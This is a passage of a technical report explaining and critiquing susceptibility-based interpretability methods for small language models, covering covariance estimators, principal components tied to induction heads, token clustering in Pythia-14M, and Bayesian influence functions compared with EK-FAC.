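A susceptibility measures how a component would respond if one token in context had slightly more weight in the data. Measuring this directly would mean changing the data and sampling the model's weights again for every token. But the response equals minus a covariance, which researchers can estimate for every token from the same set of sampled weights. Baker and colleagues used this method to build a matrix of susceptibilities for each token and attention head in the 3-million-parameter transformer. The largest pattern in the matrix is common to all the heads, and the second largest distinguishes the heads of the induction circuit from the others.

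### The response is a covariance

Suppose a researcher replaces a small fraction h of the data with data from another source. The average loss of a weight setting w changes from L(w) to

L_h(w) = L(w) + hΔL(w),

where ΔL(w) is the loss on the new source minus the loss on the original data. Apart from normalisation, this multiplies the probability of w in the localized posterior by exp(−nβhΔL(w)). Settings that do badly on the new source become less probable.

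Let φ(w) be any quantity that depends on the weights, and let ⟨φ⟩ be its average over the original posterior. Its average after the change is

⟨φ⟩_h = ⟨φ exp(−nβhΔL)⟩ / ⟨exp(−nβhΔL)⟩.

For small h, the exponential is about 1 − nβhΔL. The numerator is then ⟨φ⟩ − nβh⟨φΔL⟩, the denominator is 1 − nβh⟨ΔL⟩, and to first order in h their ratio is

⟨φ⟩_h ≈ ⟨φ⟩ − nβh( ⟨φΔL⟩ − ⟨φ⟩⟨ΔL⟩ ).

The expression in brackets is the covariance of φ and ΔL. The susceptibility χ is the rate of change of ⟨φ⟩_h with h, divided by nβ, so

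χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL).

Physicists call this kind of identity the fluctuation–dissipation theorem. Elliott and Murfet point out that statisticians have long used it to measure how much a Bayesian conclusion depends on a single observation.

To get the susceptibility for one token in context, let the new source consist of that token alone. Then ΔL is the token's loss minus the mean loss, and for a component C

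χ(C, xy) = −Cov(φ_C, ℓ_xy − L).

The mean loss appears because giving one token more weight means giving all the others less. For φ_C, Baker and colleagues use L(w) − L(w\*), the rise in average loss when only the component's weights vary. The component's estimated learning coefficient is based on the same quantity. A susceptibility is therefore roughly the rate at which the component's learning coefficient would change if the token became more common.

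Here is an invented example with four draws of one head's weights. "Excess loss" means the token's loss minus the mean loss.

| Draw | Rise in average loss | Excess loss on token A | Excess loss on token B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

For token A, the average product of the second and third columns is 0.05. Subtracting 0.25 × 0.15 leaves a covariance of 0.0125, so the susceptibility is −0.0125. For token B, the average product is 0.025, the covariance is −0.0125, and the susceptibility is +0.0125.

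We can check the identity by reweighting the draws. With nβ = 30 and h = 0.01, each draw's weight is exp(−0.3 × token A's excess loss). This reweighting lowers the average in the second column from 0.25 to 0.24625. Dividing the change by nβh = 0.3 gives −0.0125 again.

Baker and colleagues made a similar check on their model. They estimated how each head responds when 10% of the data comes from one dataset, such as legal opinions or code, and compared this response with the average per-token susceptibility in that dataset. The average should be ten times the response. Across all heads and datasets, the best-fitting slope was 9.79 and the correlation was 0.96.

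### Expression and suppression

In the example, the loss on token A is highest on the draws where changing the head has hurt the model most. The head's trained weights therefore seem to help with token A as well as with the data in general. Baker and colleagues call this expression, which corresponds to a negative susceptibility. Token B becomes easier to predict as the damage to the head gets worse, so the head normally seems to make it harder to predict. They call this suppression, which corresponds to a positive susceptibility. A head could suppress a token simply by making a different continuation more likely.

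The paper defines ψ as the covariance without the minus sign, but its table of interpretations links negative ψ to expression, which is correct only if ψ includes the minus sign. This report uses the sign convention from the rest of the paper.

A head's susceptibility for the same token can be positive or negative depending on the context. One first-layer head has positive susceptibilities for "to" in ordinary English sentences and negative ones when "to" is part of a LaTeX command for an arrow. One induction head has positive susceptibilities for slashes in web addresses and negative ones for slashes between alternatives, as in "saving/committing".

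It is less clear that the signs show what a head does. If a head expresses a token, ablating the head should raise the loss on that token. Baker and colleagues compared susceptibilities with ablation effects for two heads, on code and on mathematics, and found almost no correlation. They take this as evidence that susceptibilities contain new information, but it could also mean that "expression" is the wrong name for what a negative susceptibility measures. They also found no consistent relationship between a head's average susceptibility for a token and its direct effect on the model's score for that token.

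### A term that all heads share

The way researchers estimate susceptibilities may explain part of this. The four-draw example used one set of draws for everything. In practice, the estimator combines two sets, one in which only the head's weights vary and one in which all the model's weights vary:

χ̂ = −⟨φ_C f⟩_head + ⟨φ_C⟩_head ⟨f⟩_all, where f = ℓ_xy − L.

Elliott and Murfet show that this follows from the definition, since a change in the data alters the posterior over all the weights, while φ_C is measured only where the others are fixed. We can rearrange the formula as

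χ̂ = −Cov_head(φ_C, f) + ⟨φ_C⟩_head ( ⟨f⟩_all − ⟨f⟩_head ).

The second term can change the sign of the result. Suppose token A's excess loss averages 0.35 when all the weights vary, instead of 0.15. Its estimated susceptibility is then −0.05 + 0.25 × 0.35, or +0.0375, even though the covariance over the head's own draws is still −0.0125. If token B's average is also 0.35, its susceptibility becomes +0.0625. Token A's susceptibility is still 0.025 lower than token B's, but both are now positive.

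The average ⟨f⟩_all is the same for every head, so a token whose loss rises unusually fast when the whole model is disturbed tends to have higher susceptibilities for every head. Sampling error in that average also shifts the estimates for all heads in the same direction. The sign of a single estimate is therefore weak evidence about one head, and differences between heads are more informative.

### Splitting the matrix into patterns

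The susceptibility matrix has a row for each token in context and a column for each head. Each column requires separate sampling, and Baker and colleagues put the cost at about $5,000 for all 384 heads of Pythia-1.4B at a single checkpoint.

Before looking for patterns, researchers standardise each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Otherwise the heads with the largest values would dominate. Elliott and Murfet give a second reason. The estimator leaves out a scaling factor that differs between components and is hard to compute, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels it.

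Singular value decomposition then splits the table into a sum of patterns. Each pattern consists of one number for every token, one number for every head, and an overall strength. Its contribution to a cell is the product of the token's number, the head's number and the strength. The first pattern is as close as possible to the whole table, the second is as close as possible to what remains, and so on. The squared strengths add up to the sum of the squared entries, so each pattern's share of the variance is its squared strength divided by that sum. When the columns have a mean of zero, this is principal component analysis, in which the patterns are the principal components and a head's number is its loading.

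An invented table with four tokens and four heads has two components. Its columns already have a mean of zero and equal spread.

| Token | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Head 4 | After subtracting the row's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
| Q | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | −1, −1, 1, 1 |
| R | −2 | −2 | −4 | −4 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
| S | −4 | −4 | −2 | −2 | −1, −1, 1, 1 |

The first component gives every head the same loading and accounts for 90% of the variance. The second contrasts heads 1 and 2 with heads 3 and 4 and accounts for 10%. Subtracting each row's average removes the first component. Tokens P and R then have identical rows, although their original entries had opposite signs for every head.

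Subtracting the common component helps if that component comes mostly from the estimator or from the general fragility of some predictions. But it also discards any real difference between tokens that appears equally in all heads. Baker and colleagues keep the common component, whereas Gordon and colleagues subtract it before clustering tokens in Pythia-14M.

### The component tied to induction

Baker and colleagues (ICLR 2026) sampled 20,000 tokens from each of more than a dozen datasets, including code, patents, emails and Wikipedia. They analysed the model at step 49,900, near the end of training, using a separate matrix for each layer. A later analysis of the same model put all 16 heads in one matrix.

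| Matrix | First component | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer, 8 heads | 95.34% | 1.83% | 0.73% |
| Second layer, 8 heads | 99.14% | 0.39% | 0.11% |
| Both layers, 16 heads | 95.19% | 2.62% | 0.58% |

All the heads have similar loadings on the first component. Tokens that end a word, closing brackets and tokens that complete a repeated sequence tend to have positive values on it, while spaces and tokens that start a word tend to have negative ones. Baker and colleagues suggest this pattern shows that the model has learned where words begin and end.

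Another possible explanation is the shared term in the estimator. The end of a word is often easy to predict from its beginning, and disturbing the whole model could make many of these confident predictions worse. If so, the tokens would have positive susceptibilities for every head even if no head suppressed them. Baker and colleagues found very little correlation between susceptibility and loss, so the component isn't simply a measure of how hard a token is to predict. But sensitivity to disturbance is different from loss, and they don't report how much of the component it explains. Researchers could find out by computing the covariances from each head's own draws and seeing how much of the first component remains.

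The second component is positive for the ends of words and negative for induction patterns. Baker and colleagues count a token as part of an induction pattern if it repeats a pair of tokens from earlier in the text and the second token of the pair follows the first at most 5% of the time in the Pile. They also exclude some common tokens, such as "the" and the comma.

The heads with positive loadings on this component are the two previous-token heads and the current-token head in the first layer, and the two induction heads in the second. The other heads, including the six multigram heads in the second layer, have negative loadings. A negative token multiplied by a positive loading gives a negative contribution, so the induction circuit expresses induction patterns relative to the other heads.

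The qualification "relative to the other heads" matters because induction patterns tend to be positive on the much larger first component. One of the induction heads even has higher susceptibilities on induction patterns than on tokens in general, which, read literally, would mean that it suppresses induction. The smaller component separates the heads because the susceptibilities of the multigram heads shift further.

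The second component must have both positive and negative loadings because it is perpendicular to a first component whose loadings are nearly equal. The interesting result is which heads have positive loadings and which have negative ones. There are 127 ways to divide eight heads into two groups, so a random division would match the known roles in one layer less than 1% of the time. The division by sign matches them in both layers, and Baker and colleagues report the same result in three more models trained from different seeds. Different heads perform induction in those models, so a head's position in the network can't explain the match.

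They also repeated the analysis with ten random samples of tokens, and the loadings barely changed. The result therefore probably doesn't depend on the choice of text, but this check doesn't test whether it depends on the sampling of the weights. They used four chains of 100 draws, so a correlation near zero would have a standard error of at least 0.05.

A third component has some connection to brackets. Closing brackets have negative values on it, and earlier ablations had linked three of its five heads with positive loadings to bracket matching. Baker and colleagues consider this correspondence weaker than the one for induction.

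Another of their analyses uses whole datasets instead of tokens and covers 29 checkpoints from the start of training to step 49,900. The six multigram heads in the second layer have strong negative loadings on its second component, and the two induction heads have them on its third. This again separates the two kinds of head, but the two analyses aren't fully independent, because a dataset's susceptibility is an average over its tokens.

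### The induction pattern during training

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) computed the per-token susceptibilities of the same model throughout training. Their matrix has 260,000 rows and 16 columns. They plotted the rows using UMAP, which arranges points in two or three dimensions so that points close together in the original 16 dimensions mostly stay close. They coloured each token by a type defined in advance, such as induction pattern, number or spacing.

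At step 900, the types are mostly mixed together, and the first component accounts for 98.8% of the variance. The average susceptibility of induction patterns starts to rise slowly around step 2,000 and begins to rise quickly sometime before step 10,000. In the plot, induction patterns and word endings are not separated along the second component at step 9,000 but are clearly separated by step 17,500. Over the same period, the second component's share of the variance among induction patterns grows from 2.3% to 6.4%.

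This is when the induction heads form, according to their attention patterns. The timing makes it more likely that the component is related to induction. If it reflected a difference between common and rare tokens, or between word beginnings and endings, it should have appeared much earlier.

However, when both layers are in the same matrix, the second component mostly contrasts the layers, with broadly positive loadings in the first layer and negative ones in the second. The previous-token and current-token heads have the largest loadings in the first layer, and the induction heads have the least negative loadings in the second. A researcher who didn't already know the circuit could find its heads by comparing loadings within each layer, but not by taking all the heads with positive loadings.

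### An unexpected group of spaces

Wang and colleagues also found a group in the plots that they had not expected. At the end of training, many spacing tokens, mainly spaces that follow other spaces, stick out from the rest of the points in a shape the researchers call the spacing fin. On average, the further out a token lies, the more spacing tokens come just before it. Some tokens at the edge follow hundreds of spaces, and the longest run in the sample had 665.

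At step 9,000, these tokens form a separate cluster. By step 17,500 they have joined one end of the main body, near the ordinary single spaces, and later they also join it near the newlines. All four training runs end with a spacing fin, but only two pass through a stage with a clearly separate cluster.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the model has learned to tell spacing tokens apart and count them, perhaps using many heads, which would help it predict indentation in code. But they haven't found a mechanism, and the order of the tokens could arise without counting. The model may be more confident that another space comes next when the run of spaces is longer, so the order could reflect confidence instead. A run of spaces is also a repeated sequence, so the induction heads may help continue it, even though the definition of an induction pattern excludes such runs.

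If the model counts, it should predict the end of the indentation better than if it merely continues the run. Researchers could test this by comparing runs of different lengths on which the model is equally confident, and by ablating heads to see which ones affect its predictions at the end of a run. If ablating the induction heads causes most of the increase in error there, the spacing fin may not involve a new mechanism.

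UMAP can create clusters and distort distances, so Wang and colleagues varied its settings widely and ignored anything that didn't appear every time. The group is probably not a product of one setting, but it isn't visible in a plot of the first three principal components, where its tokens sit in the middle of a dense cluster. Wang and colleagues conclude that the information separating it lies in the fourth component, which accounts for only 0.33% of the variance, or in later ones.

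### What low dimension means with 16 columns

A matrix with 16 columns can have at most 16 components, however many mechanisms the model contains. If the heads responded independently, each component would account for about 6% of the variance. The first component accounts for 95%, so the heads respond in very similar ways. This is little evidence of how many mechanisms there are, because hundreds of kinds of token could occupy different places in a space with only three dimensions.

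The variance left after we remove the first component is less concentrated. The second component accounts for 54% of it and the third for 12%. The fourth, fifth and sixth account for 7%, 6% and 5%, which is about what each would have if the variance were spread evenly over 15 dimensions. When components have such similar shares, small changes in the data can mix them, so interpreting each one as a separate structure in the model is risky. But one or more of these components seem to separate the spacing tokens, so a pattern with a small share of the variance can still be important.

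Neither paper reports the same analysis on a shuffled matrix, or on the model before training. Analysing the untrained model would be a useful test of the first component. If that component already accounts for most of the variance at step 0, it can't come from anything the model has learned about words. Baker and colleagues computed susceptibilities for whole datasets at step 0, but analysed them together with the later checkpoints. The earliest plot in *Embryology* is from step 900, when the model has already learned to predict the next token from the current one.

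Shuffling each head's values only among occurrences of the same token would be more informative than shuffling each column separately, which would be too easy a test because it destroys all agreement between heads. The restricted shuffle preserves each token's average and removes the effect of its context. The second component may depend partly on which tokens are common. Wang and colleagues note that words such as "the" and "and" lie on the opposite side from induction patterns, and the definition of an induction pattern excludes those words. If the second component still separated the induction heads after the restricted shuffle, it would depend at least partly on token identity, not only on whether the text repeats itself.

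## Clustering tokens by their susceptibilities

The main components of the susceptibility matrix separate only a few broad kinds of token. To look for finer groups, Gordon and colleagues clustered the rows of the matrix for Pythia-14M. They found 510 clusters, most with a recognisable theme, such as months of the year or closing HTML tags. Tokens may cluster together because the model predicts them by the same mechanism, or just because they are the same token or come from the same kind of document.

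### Building a graph of similar tokens

The researchers sampled 60,000 tokens in context from each of 13 subsets of the Pile, or 780,000 in total. The subsets include code, patents, legal opinions, emails and computer-generated mathematics problems. They estimated the susceptibilities from four chains of 100 draws each, with nβ = 3 and γ = 300.

The paper describes the matrix's columns as attention heads, but Pythia-14M has 24 heads and 32 columns. The column counts for all six models studied fit one column per head, one per MLP, and two more, which may be the layers that convert tokens to activations and back.

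They standardised each column and then subtracted each row's average, because the pattern common to all components would otherwise dominate the distances between tokens. The first principal component accounts for 71% of the variance in this model.

Next they connected each token to its 45 nearest neighbours. The edge between tokens i and j has the weight

exp( −d² / (σ_i σ_j) ),

where d is the distance between their rows and σ_i is the distance from i to its 45th nearest neighbour. If σ is the same for both tokens, the edge has weight 0.37 when d equals σ and 0.78 when d is half of σ. Since each token sets its own scale, a thinly spread group can have edges as strong as those in a tightly packed one.

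### Finding clusters by conductance

A good cluster has strong edges inside it and weak edges to the rest of the graph. Conductance measures this. For a set S, it is

(total weight of the edges leaving S) / min( vol(S), vol(everything else) ).

A token's degree is the total weight of its edges, and vol(S) is the sum of the degrees in S. Conductance ranges from 0, when no edges leave the set, to 1, when no edges lie inside it.

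Suppose a graph has six points. Edges of weight 1 join A, B and C to one another, and D, E and F to one another. An edge of weight 0.5 joins C to D. The points in the set {A, B, C} have degrees of 2, 2 and 2.5, so the set's volume is 6.5. Only the edge of weight 0.5 leaves the set, so its conductance is 0.5/6.5, or about 0.08.

An algorithm can't check every possible set in a graph of 780,000 tokens. Gordon and colleagues instead rank the tokens around a starting token, or seed, using personalized PageRank. This imagines a walker who follows edges at random, preferring strong ones, and at each step has a fixed chance of jumping back to the seed. A token's rank is the share of time the walker spends there. In the small graph, a walker who starts at A and jumps back with probability 0.2 spends 37% of the time at A, 25% at C, 23% at B, 7% at D, and 4% each at E and F. The algorithm adds the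 points in that order and computes the conductance each time:

| Set | Weight leaving | Smaller volume | Conductance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |
| A, C | 2.5 | 4.5 | 0.56 |
| A, C, B | 0.5 | 6.5 | 0.08 |
| A, C, B, D | 2 | 4 | 0.50 |
| A, C, B, D, E | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |

It keeps the set with the lowest conductance, which here is {A, B, C}.

In the real graph, the walker jumps back with probability 0.001, and an approximation limits the ranking to roughly 10,000 tokens around the seed. Most seeds fall in a large, dense region where the best set includes nearly everything the walker reached. If the best set includes more than 99% of the ranked tokens, the algorithm rejects the set and stops using any of those tokens as seeds. If the set has fewer than 20 tokens, the algorithm discards only the seed. Otherwise, it records the set as a cluster and removes its tokens from the pool of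 seeds. The algorithm repeats this with new random seeds until fewer than 0.1% of the tokens remain in the pool.

### Why clusters might form

Gordon and colleagues explain the clusters by patterns in the text, which they call modes. The modes come from a table with a column for every possible context and a row for every possible next token, where each cell contains the probability of that token after that context. Singular value decomposition splits this table, once adjusted for how common each context is, into modes that each pair a pattern over contexts with a pattern over next tokens.

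Their example has three equally common contexts that end in a full stop. A capitalised word always follows the first, a newline always follows the second, and either can follow the third. If both continuations are equally likely after the third context, the decomposition gives an average mode and a contrast mode. The average mode gives equal weight to all three contexts and to both continuations. The contrast mode sets the first context against the second and capitalised words against newlines. The third context has zero weight in the contrast mode, even if one continuation is more likely to follow it than the other.

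A token in context has a score, called a propensity, for every combination of a context pattern and a token pattern. The propensity is the context's weight in the first multiplied by the token's weight in the second. These are the values for the example, leaving out a further context pattern with a singular value of zero:

| Prediction | Average context, average token | Contrast context, contrast token | Average context, contrast token | Contrast context, average token |
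|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital after context 1 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Newline after context 2 | 0.71 | 0.87 | −0.71 | −0.87 |
| Capital after context 3 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Newline after context 3 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | 0 |

Gordon and colleagues prove that the susceptibilities of a token in context are a weighted sum:

χ_xy = Σ s_αβ(xy) χ_αβ − χ̄.

Here s_αβ(xy) is the propensity for context pattern α and token pattern β, which depends only on the text. χ_αβ is the list of the components' responses to that combination, and χ̄ is a constant that makes the average susceptibility zero. If many tokens have high propensities for the same mode and the model responds strongly to it, their susceptibilities should shift in the same direction and form a cluster.

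The formula is exact, but that explanation doesn't follow from it. Gordon and colleagues give most weight to the matched combinations, in which both patterns come from the same mode. But in the table, a capital after context 1 and a newline after context 2 have identical scores on both matched combinations and differ only on the mismatched ones. In Pythia-14M, the real versions of these predictions fall into different clusters, with several for capitalised words after full stops and another for newlines. The mismatched combinations must therefore matter too, so a cluster needn't correspond to a single mode.

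A deeper problem is that it's unclear what it means for two tokens to follow their contexts for similar reasons. If we multiply the first two rows of the table together column by column and add the results, we get zero, so the two lists of propensities are perpendicular. When we include every pattern, the same is true of any two different tokens in context, however alike they seem. Their propensities can look similar only if we ignore the weaker modes, as Gordon and colleagues acknowledge when they introduce a cutoff. Their argument then works only if the model barely responds to the modes beyond the cutoff. That is plausible for a small model, but it is an assumption that the decomposition can't justify.

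Nobody can check the assumption directly on real text. Long contexts almost never repeat, so researchers can't estimate the table of probabilities or compute its modes. The link between a cluster and a mode is therefore a hypothesis. Researchers could test it by training a model on text from an artificial grammar whose probabilities are all known, and comparing the model's clusters with the true modes.

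### The clusters in Pythia-14M

Claude Opus 4.5 labeled the 510 clusters, and the researchers reviewed the labels by hand. Some clusters are fixed phrases, such as "States" after "United". Others contain many different tokens, such as prepositions after passive verbs, or "thus", "therefore" and "hence". One consists of newlines in legal text wrapped to a fixed width, where the model has to predict the end of a line from its length. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* found a similar group by clustering gradients, so finding it doesn't require susceptibilities.

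Some clusters seem to form sequences. For HTML, separate clusters cover the opening angle bracket, the tag name, the attributes, the start of the closing tag, and the name inside the closing tag. Gordon and colleagues suggest that the model has linked structures for predicting each part. They identified these sequences from the clusters' contents and did not test whether the model uses one part to predict the next.

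The 510 clusters probably represent fewer than 510 distinct patterns. Two clusters have the same label, for the "d" in legal citations such as "F.2d". Two more contain "States" after "United", and several contain "and" after a comma. The limit of roughly 10,000 ranked tokens may explain some of this, since the algorithm has to split a pattern with more tokens than that or reject it as part of the dense region. Full stops at the end of ordinary sentences form a visible group in the researchers' plot but have no cluster of their own.

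According to the paper, its authors checked 30 randomly selected clusters, but the appendix shows 30 examples from each of 12 clusters, only some of which they chose at random. Excluding examples marked as uncertain, more than 90% fit their cluster's theme in seven of the 12. The three largest clusters, which contain 88% of the tokens in the 12, are not among those seven. In one of them, which has 5,122 tokens with capital letters, only 56% of the examples fit. A typical small cluster may therefore match its theme much more consistently than the large clusters that contain most of the tokens.

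### Function, token identity and source

Gordon and colleagues argue that the clusters reflect what a token does, because the same token can appear in different clusters and different tokens can appear in the same one. For example, asterisks used for multiplication are in different clusters from asterisks that mark italics. The source of the text could explain this separation for one multiplication cluster, which comes from the generated mathematics problems, while the italics come from scientific writing. A second multiplication cluster is better evidence because it includes asterisks from mathematics problems, code and scientific papers.

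Opening brackets probably don't avoid this problem. Brackets in functions, as in f(x), and brackets before multiple-choice options, as in (a), are in separate clusters even though both come from the mathematics problems. But they are probably different tokens, because Pythia's tokenizer usually joins a space to the character after it, and only the multiple-choice bracket has a space before it. Opening and closing quotation marks are often different tokens for the same reason, as are the dollar signs that begin and end mathematics in LaTeX.

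The token "00" is a clearer case, with one cluster for times such as 12:00 and another for hexadecimal numbers such as 0x00. Both clusters include examples from code. Even here, the preceding character is enough to tell the two uses apart, so the separation doesn't show that the model uses different mechanisms for them.

The evidence for grouping different tokens is also mixed. When used as variables after a multiplication sign, the letters h, u, y, o and w share one cluster, but s and t are in another and z is in a third. Most clusters contain little variety, though they aren't just lists of identical tokens. The average entropy of the tokens in a cluster is 1.23, which is equivalent to about 2.3 equally common tokens if the unit is bits, or 3.4 if it is nats.

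Researchers could separate these explanations by clustering only the occurrences of a single token in a single source, such as commas in legal opinions. Any remaining groups would have to depend on context.

### Do the clusters depend on the method?

To test whether the shape of the loss matters, the researchers repeated the analysis with nβ set to 0. This removes the loss from the localized posterior and leaves only random noise around the checkpoint. They found 288 clusters, with an average size of 567 tokens instead of 976 and an average entropy of 0.94 instead of 1.23. Opening and closing quotation marks were no longer separated.

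This is good evidence that the loss affects the result. With the original settings, the loss outweighs the pull towards the checkpoint only in directions with curvature above 100, so a fairly small number of steep directions may be responsible. But removing the loss also lets the weights move further in those directions, so the noise may damage the model more. A fairer comparison would adjust the noise until both versions changed the predictions by the same amount.

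The clusters also depend on the number of neighbours, the limits on cluster size and the random choice of seeds. Gordon and colleagues say that the results are robust to reasonable changes in the settings, but they don't report how many tokens stay together when the settings change. They also describe rejecting sets whose conductance is too high, but the published algorithm has no such limit.

Their claim that each token belongs to exactly one cluster conflicts with the cluster sizes. The 510 clusters average 976 tokens, so they can contain at most about 498,000 of the 780,000 tokens, and at least 36% have no cluster. The published algorithm could also put a token in two clusters, because it removes clustered tokens only from the pool of seeds.

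Assigning every token to one cluster would fit poorly with the theory, in which each token's susceptibilities mix responses to many modes. A token that depends on two patterns might end up in the cluster for either one, or between the two clusters and in neither.

### Comparison with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to reconstruct a model's activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active on any one token. These features often respond to recognisable patterns, such as dates. No trained autoencoders were available for Pythia-14M, so Gordon and colleagues used ones trained on three layers of Pythia-70M, with 32,768 features per layer.

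They took up to 30 examples from each cluster, each with about 60 tokens of surrounding text. They counted a feature as active on an example if its activation on the clustered token was at least 0.1 and in roughly the top 10% for that stretch of text. A feature matched a cluster if it was active on at least 80% of the examples. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8%) had a match. For example, one feature was active on 90% of the examples in a cluster of "True" and "False" answers and on 0.2% of examples from other clusters.

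The overall rate is hard to interpret because there is no figure for how often other groups of tokens would match. With about 98,000 features available, a random set of commas might easily match a feature for commas. A better baseline would replace each cluster with random occurrences of the same tokens from the same sources.

Nearly all the matching features were active on less than 5% of examples from other clusters, but a feature could pass this check and still match several unrelated clusters. One feature is listed as the match for five clusters, including "Let" at the start of a mathematics problem, "usepackage" in LaTeX, and the "D" in a function name in code. Five clusters are only 1% of the total, so they would barely affect the baseline.

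However, using a different model may have lowered the match rate, and a cluster without a match isn't necessarily wrong. The comparison shows that the two methods pick up some of the same patterns, but showing that the model uses a separate mechanism for each one would require ablation or patching.

### Larger models

Gordon and colleagues tested whether the clusters persist in five larger models, with up to 1.4 billion parameters. They kept the same groups of tokens but rebuilt the graph from each larger model's susceptibilities. The groups had conductance well below 1 in every model, while random sets of tokens had conductance close to 1.

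Random sets are a weak baseline. With a random set of 1,000 tokens out of 780,000, only about 0.1% of the edge weight would stay inside the set. Much more could stay inside a group of tokens that have nothing in common except being commas. The result shows that tokens that respond alike in the smallest model tend to respond alike in larger ones too, but all the models learned from the same text, and the similarity could again come from token identity or source.

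When the researchers clustered each larger model from scratch, they found fewer groups:

| Parameters in the model | Clusters | Columns in the matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 510 | 32 |
| 31 million | 358 | 56 |
| 70 million | 254 | 56 |
| 160 million | 311 | 158 |
| 410 million | 241 | 410 |
| 1.4 billion | 249 | 410 |

They suggest three possible reasons. The weights of a larger model may be harder to sample, distances may be noisier with more columns, and larger models may respond to more modes, which would blur the boundaries between clusters.

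The number of columns can't fully explain the number of clusters. The 31-million- and 70-million-parameter models have the same number of columns but differ by 104 clusters, and the 160-million-parameter model has more clusters than the 70-million one even though it has nearly three times as many columns. Most of the patterns in the larger models were already among the Pythia-14M clusters, whereas some new patterns should appear if larger models responded to more modes.

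Poor sampling is a plausible cause, since every model had only 400 draws. Running longer chains on one of the larger models would test this. If the number of clusters rose towards 510, sampling error was probably hiding some of them. If it stayed the same, it would make more sense to try dictionary learning, another of the researchers' suggestions. This would describe each token's susceptibilities as a combination of several patterns. But the largest models already needed up to 40 GPUs for as long as five days, so longer chains would take a lot of compute.

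## Measuring the influence of training tokens by covariance

The clusters in Pythia-14M come from comparing tokens indirectly, through the responses of the model's components. Researchers can also compare two tokens directly. A susceptibility is minus the covariance between a token's loss and some quantity that depends on the weights, and that quantity can be the loss on another token. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, call the result the Bayesian influence function:

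influence of i on j = −Cov(ℓ_i, ℓ_j).

The influence of token i on token j is an estimate of how the loss on j would change if i had more weight in the training data. A negative value means that training more on i should help the model predict j. Kreer and colleagues' formula leaves out the mean loss because they give one example more weight without giving the others less. Elliott and Murfet subtract the mean loss from both tokens' losses, as they do for susceptibilities.

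### Three tables

A researcher who records every token's loss on every draw can compute three kinds of table:

| Table | What a cell contains | Weights that vary |
|---|---|---|
| Token by token | Minus the covariance of two tokens' losses | All |
| Token by component | The component's susceptibility to the token | All in one set of draws, only the component's in another |
| Training token by component, for one query token | Minus the covariance of the training token's loss and the query's loss | Only the component's |

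The token-by-token table needs only one set of draws. The other two tables need a separate set for each component, but the same sets can be used for both.

The table for one query follows from the general definition. It estimates how extra weight on a training token would change the query's loss if only one component could adapt. If the query is the second "Art" in a document about "Prior Art", a repeated surname might have a large influence through the induction heads and almost none through other heads. Subtracting the mean loss from the training token's loss and then averaging over all queries gives the part of the susceptibility that comes from the component's own draws. None of the experiments below computes the table for single components.

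### Comparison with the classical influence function

Statisticians have long estimated influence without sampling. The classical influence function is

−g_jᵀ H⁻¹ g_i,

where g_i and g_j are the gradients of the two losses at the trained weights and H is the Hessian of the total training loss. Suppose a model has one weight, the total loss has curvature 10, and the losses on i and j have slopes 2 and 3. Increasing i's weight in the data by a small amount h moves the minimum by −2h/10, which changes j's loss by −0.6h.

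This calculation assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss has positive curvature in every direction. With a curvature of 0.001, the predicted change would be −6,000h, and with a curvature of zero it would be undefined. Neural networks have many nearly flat directions, so researchers usually add a constant, called damping, to every curvature. Adding 1 in this example changes the two predictions to about −0.55h and −6h.

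The pull towards the checkpoint in the localized posterior plays the same role as damping. Kreer and colleagues show that if the posterior is bell-shaped, the leading term of the Bayesian influence function is the damped classical one. The next term depends on the curvature of the two tokens' losses, so the tokens can influence each other even if their losses have zero slope at the checkpoint. The derivation assumes that the loss curves in every direction, which Kreer and colleagues acknowledge is false for neural networks. The two methods therefore agree where the classical one is valid, but experiments are needed to show whether the covariance predicts anything useful elsewhere.

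Both methods give most weight to flat directions. With nβ = 100 and γ = 10, a direction with curvature 0.1 counts about 50 times as much as one with curvature 10, if the tokens' slopes are the same along both. This could help find rare mechanisms, because a mechanism that few tokens need has little effect on the average loss. It also means a large influence can come from weights that matter little for most text.

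The methods differ more in the computation they require than in their formulas. The Hessian of a large network is too big to invert, so Kreer and colleagues compare their method with EK-FAC, an approximation that builds each layer's part of the matrix from two smaller ones. EK-FAC requires a lot of initial computation, which grows with the cube of a layer's width, but it can then handle many queries efficiently. It covers only linear and convolutional layers. Sampling works for any differentiable model and skips that initial computation, but the researcher has to compute the loss on every training example and query at every draw. Those computations give the loss on each token separately, so a token-by-token table takes little more computation than one for whole sequences, whereas EK-FAC would need a separate pass for every token.

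For an image model with about 2 million parameters, EK-FAC was around five times as fast as sampling. For the largest Pythia models tested, with 400 training sequences, 18 queries and 2,000 draws, sampling was about 100 times as fast as EK-FAC and used the same amount of GPU memory. That comparison measured only speed and memory use, because retraining models of that size would have taken too much compute.

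### Predicting the results of retraining

To test the accuracy of the influence estimates, Kreer and colleagues retrained a small image classifier, ResNet-9, on many random subsets of the CIFAR-10 image collection. They used the estimates to predict the loss on each query after training on each subset, and measured how well the predictions correlated with the actual losses. Over five repetitions of the experiment, their method matched EK-FAC to within the margin of error, doing slightly worse when the subsets came from a larger pool of images and slightly better when the pool was small. Both were more accurate than two gradient-based methods that need less computation.

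The evidence for language models is weaker. When Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M, EK-FAC predicted the results of retraining better than their method did. They attribute this to the greater difficulty of sampling a language model's weights. Gordon and colleagues found their 510 clusters in the same model, so the same difficulty may have affected the clusters.

In Pythia-2.8B, the most highly correlated token pairs include "She" and the French "elle", "3" and "three", and "objectives" and "goals". These pairs show that the method can link different tokens with related meanings, but they are selected examples, and tokens with related meanings don't necessarily share a mechanism.

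### The loss kernel

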